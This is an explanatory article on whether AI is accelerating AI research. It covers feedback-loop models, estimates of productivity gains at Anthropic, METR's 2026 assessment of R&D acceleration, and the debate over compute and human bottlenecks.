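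*E* can also fall as progress continues. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute. If agents make one 100 times as efficient, total compute falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with whatever is holding it back.

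The model also separates narrow capability, which helps with improving algorithms, from broad capability, which matters for the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capability, so agents could become much better at speeding up training code, where changes can be tested quickly, without becoming much better at running a business. Broad capability also accelerates only if its link to efficiency doesn't weaken too quickly. If *E* is 1.1 but that link weakens by 0.2% for every 1% rise in *A*, the relevant total is 0.9, so broad capability does not accelerate.

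### Putting numbers into the model

To estimate whether AI has reached the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (research productivity gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

They take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate the last quantity at 6.5. The remaining quantity, the proportional increase in research productivity from each additional ECI point, must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

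To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. A year later, Anthropic's researchers estimated that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising.

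They call the calculation very rough, and changing a single input can reverse the answer. Other published estimates have algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. On the other hand, the fourfold gain is a self-reported estimate of what staff produce, and research also needs computing power for experiments. If staff account for 55% of research input, as one estimate suggests, a fourfold gain in their work raises research productivity by a factor of 2.1, or about 5% per point.

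The productivity gain per point could also have risen recently. The condition depends on what the next point adds, which could exceed 15% even if the average since early 2025 does not. To average 15% per point over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

### What a larger investment share changes

An AI company can speed up research by giving it more of its computing power. To see what this does to the feedback loop, let

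d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*n*,

where *k* stands for the resources that go into research and *n* for the total elasticity *E*. If *A* starts at 1 and *n* is 0.5, the solution is *A* = (1 + *kt*/2)². If *n* is 1.2, it is *A* = (1 − 0.2*kt*)^(−5), which becomes infinite when *t* = 5/*k*.

| Time | *n* = 0.5, *k* = 0.5 | *n* = 0.5, *k* = 1 | *n* = 1.2, *k* = 0.5 | *n* = 1.2, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
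| 2 | 2.3 | 4 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 12.9 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 12.3 | 32 | infinite |
| 8 | 9 | 25 | 3,125 | |
| 10 | 12.3 | 36 | infinite | |

Doubling *k* halves the time *A* takes to reach any given level, whatever the exponent *n*. With *n* = 0.5, the growth rate falls from 50% per unit of time at the start to 14% at time 10 if *k* = 0.5, and from 100% to 17% if *k* = 1. By then, the larger investment has made *A* about three times as high, but its growth rate is only slightly higher. With *n* = 1.2, growth accelerates at both values of *k*, and *A* becomes infinite at time 10 if *k* = 0.5 and at time 5 if *k* = 1. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model would stop applying before then.

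The share of resources that goes into research therefore affects how soon AI reaches a given level of capability, while the exponent determines whether growth accelerates. But a share that keeps rising as AI improves can also make growth accelerate. Suppose *n* is 0.9, but the company also raises *k* in proportion to *A*^0.3 by moving more computing power to research. The combined exponent is 1.2, so growth accelerates. The share can't exceed 100%, so a company that started at 20% would reach the limit when *A* had grown about 214-fold, and growth would then slow.

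Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, based on the reproduction number used to study epidemics. Here the number is *g*/*σ*, where *g* is the increase in research productivity from an improvement in AI, after losses in review, testing and deployment, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Improvements amplify one another when the ratio exceeds one. More computing power or spending makes progress faster but leaves the ratio unchanged.

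Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement shows up in the next AI system. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, a small lead can't grow faster than ln(1.5)/0.5, or 0.81 a year, however much computing power a company has. The lead would take at least ten months to double. This is another reason to treat harness studies and model training separately. A new harness can start helping with research the same day, while a new model takes far longer to train and test.

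Companies also learn from one another. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither company would amplify improvements on its own, but the two together would, because the combined number is 1.1. An assessment of only one company could miss this.

### How companies divide their computing power

The best public figures on computing power are for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that final training runs took 10% of the company's research compute. The other 90% went to experiments and to training that did not directly produce a released model. The title of You's article, *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, implies that serving users took less than half of the company's total compute. Other researchers estimated similar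 ratios of experiments to final training for several Chinese companies.

A brief search found no estimate for 2026 of how any company divides its computing power between research and serving users. The division has probably changed since 2024, because companies now run large numbers of agents to do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI did not give the current share, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data from any company on how much it spends on running models for research.

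This missing number affects the calibration. If spending on agents has made research inputs grow much faster than threefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency gains have not sped up to match, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

It is also hard to apply "investment" to a company in the same way as to an agent. Customers pay to use a model, and the company can spend that money on more chips for research. Moving all its computing power to research could therefore speed up the current year's work but slow the next year's.

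### What Anthropic reports gaining

Anthropic has published more about the effect of AI on its own research than about its computing power. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Favaro and Clark write that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold.

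Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold rise in code means for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. The estimate changes little if other work limits how useful extra code is, because AI would then have to make coding enormously faster for code output to rise eightfold, and this would free much time for the other work. Code quality affects the estimate more. If AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the gain falls to about 2 times.

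Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Using the estimate that staff account for 55% of research input, Kwa calculates that the 2.8-fold gain would make research 1.8 times as fast overall. Doubling the overall speed would take a 3.5-fold gain. This is Kwa's own view, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

Anthropic's other results suggest that the gains are concentrated in making code run faster, with weaker evidence of gains in choosing what to do next. In one recurring test, models have to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Mythos Preview a 52-fold one in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models for a better next step. Another model judged Mythos Preview's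 suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

Agents also ran a whole research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents used a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

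Two METR findings give reason to discount the surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In a wider survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in their speed. People who report only speed will therefore tend to overstate how much more they achieve.

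### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside assessment avoids some of these problems by measuring the models that the research produced. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the staff concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

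Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, applied to released and unreleased models. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

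When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check parts of the growth estimate but must largely take the 80% figure on trust.

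Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress:

1. Capability also depends on training compute, which AI has not sped up. Better methods must therefore be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Finding those methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
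3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. This agrees with the calculation, but people often overestimate such gains.

Cotra's tenfold gain is much larger than Kwa's 2.8-fold one, partly because Kwa used data from the second quarter, before Anthropic had its latest models. The rest of the difference may come from the estimate of how much overall progress has sped up. If better methods account for half of capability growth and the true speedup is 1.4 times instead of 2, methods must be arriving 1.8 times as fast as before. Researchers' output would then have to rise to about 3.2 times its previous level, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. That is close to Kwa's figure.

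METR's finding does not show that acceleration is self-sustaining. Staff and computing power were growing throughout, and the definition requires progress to speed up without that growth. A faster pace also does not prove that AI is the cause. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and a new training method is the more obvious explanation for it. Epoch AI also cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's estimate has the same limit because it covers well-defined tasks.

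### The dispute over bottlenecks

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argue that automating AI research could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive rapid acceleration. Their best argument starts from the fact that AI researchers, unlike human researchers, can multiply as algorithms improve. If a discovery that doubles algorithmic efficiency also halves the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

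With a return to research of 1, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, fully automated research would be exactly at the threshold even if the AI researchers became no more capable, and any increase in their ability would push it over. This assumes that research needs only AI researchers. If experiments account for 45% of research input and the compute for them stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research input by only about 1.5, and the total elasticity is 0.55. Greater ability would have to supply the remaining 0.45, and much of the disagreement is about whether it can.

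Those who expect bottlenecks point out that AI research has always advanced alongside rapid growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements in efficiency depended on training larger models. In an extreme version of this view, capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is training compute. With *T* = 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. However good the AI researchers were, progress would stop until someone built more chips.

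One reply is that researchers found methods suited to large models because their companies kept buying more chips. If chips were scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that need fewer. Nobody has tested how many such methods exist. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used past prices to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for limited experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

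A separate objection is that returns may diminish because agents quickly use up the improvements that are easy to test. Favaro and Clark reply that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this kind of work. If Favaro and Clark are right, AI could speed up a large part of research without producing a major new idea. Growth would still slow if the difficulty of finding incremental improvements rose faster than agents' ability to find them.

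People can also become the bottleneck. If AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes only five times as fast, a limit known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Automated review could ease this bottleneck, but in Anthropic's test it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, leaving the rest for people or better tools to find.

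METR's assessment is the best recent evidence for rapid acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. The pace also surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR looked only about a year ahead, so its finding doesn't rule out the limits on chips and data that sceptics expect later.

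Money could loosen those limits. Davidson and three economists showed in 2026 that several feedback loops can together produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if none would alone. Suppose the loop through better algorithms has a strength of 0.6. More capable AI also earns money for training compute and data, which adds 0.25, and for research compute, which adds 0.2. The total is 1.05. The loops that depend on money are slower, because earning it and building data centres takes time. They can also meet local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

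Many forecasts depend little on whether an acceleration is self-sustaining. Kwa notes that compute is tripling each year, which by itself raises research input about 1.6 times a year. If compute grew eightfold over two years and researchers became 3.5 times as productive, total research input would be 5.1 times as large, though AI's contribution alone would only have doubled it. Capability could then advance very quickly even with *E* below one, as long as companies could keep buying chips.

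In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, and AI could reach the point Clark describes without growth in effective compute tripling.

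Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that would narrow the dispute. A company could randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute its research teams get, then compare their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would save money. The company could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone sped up progress nearly as much as doubling both, the case for a compute bottleneck would be much weaker.
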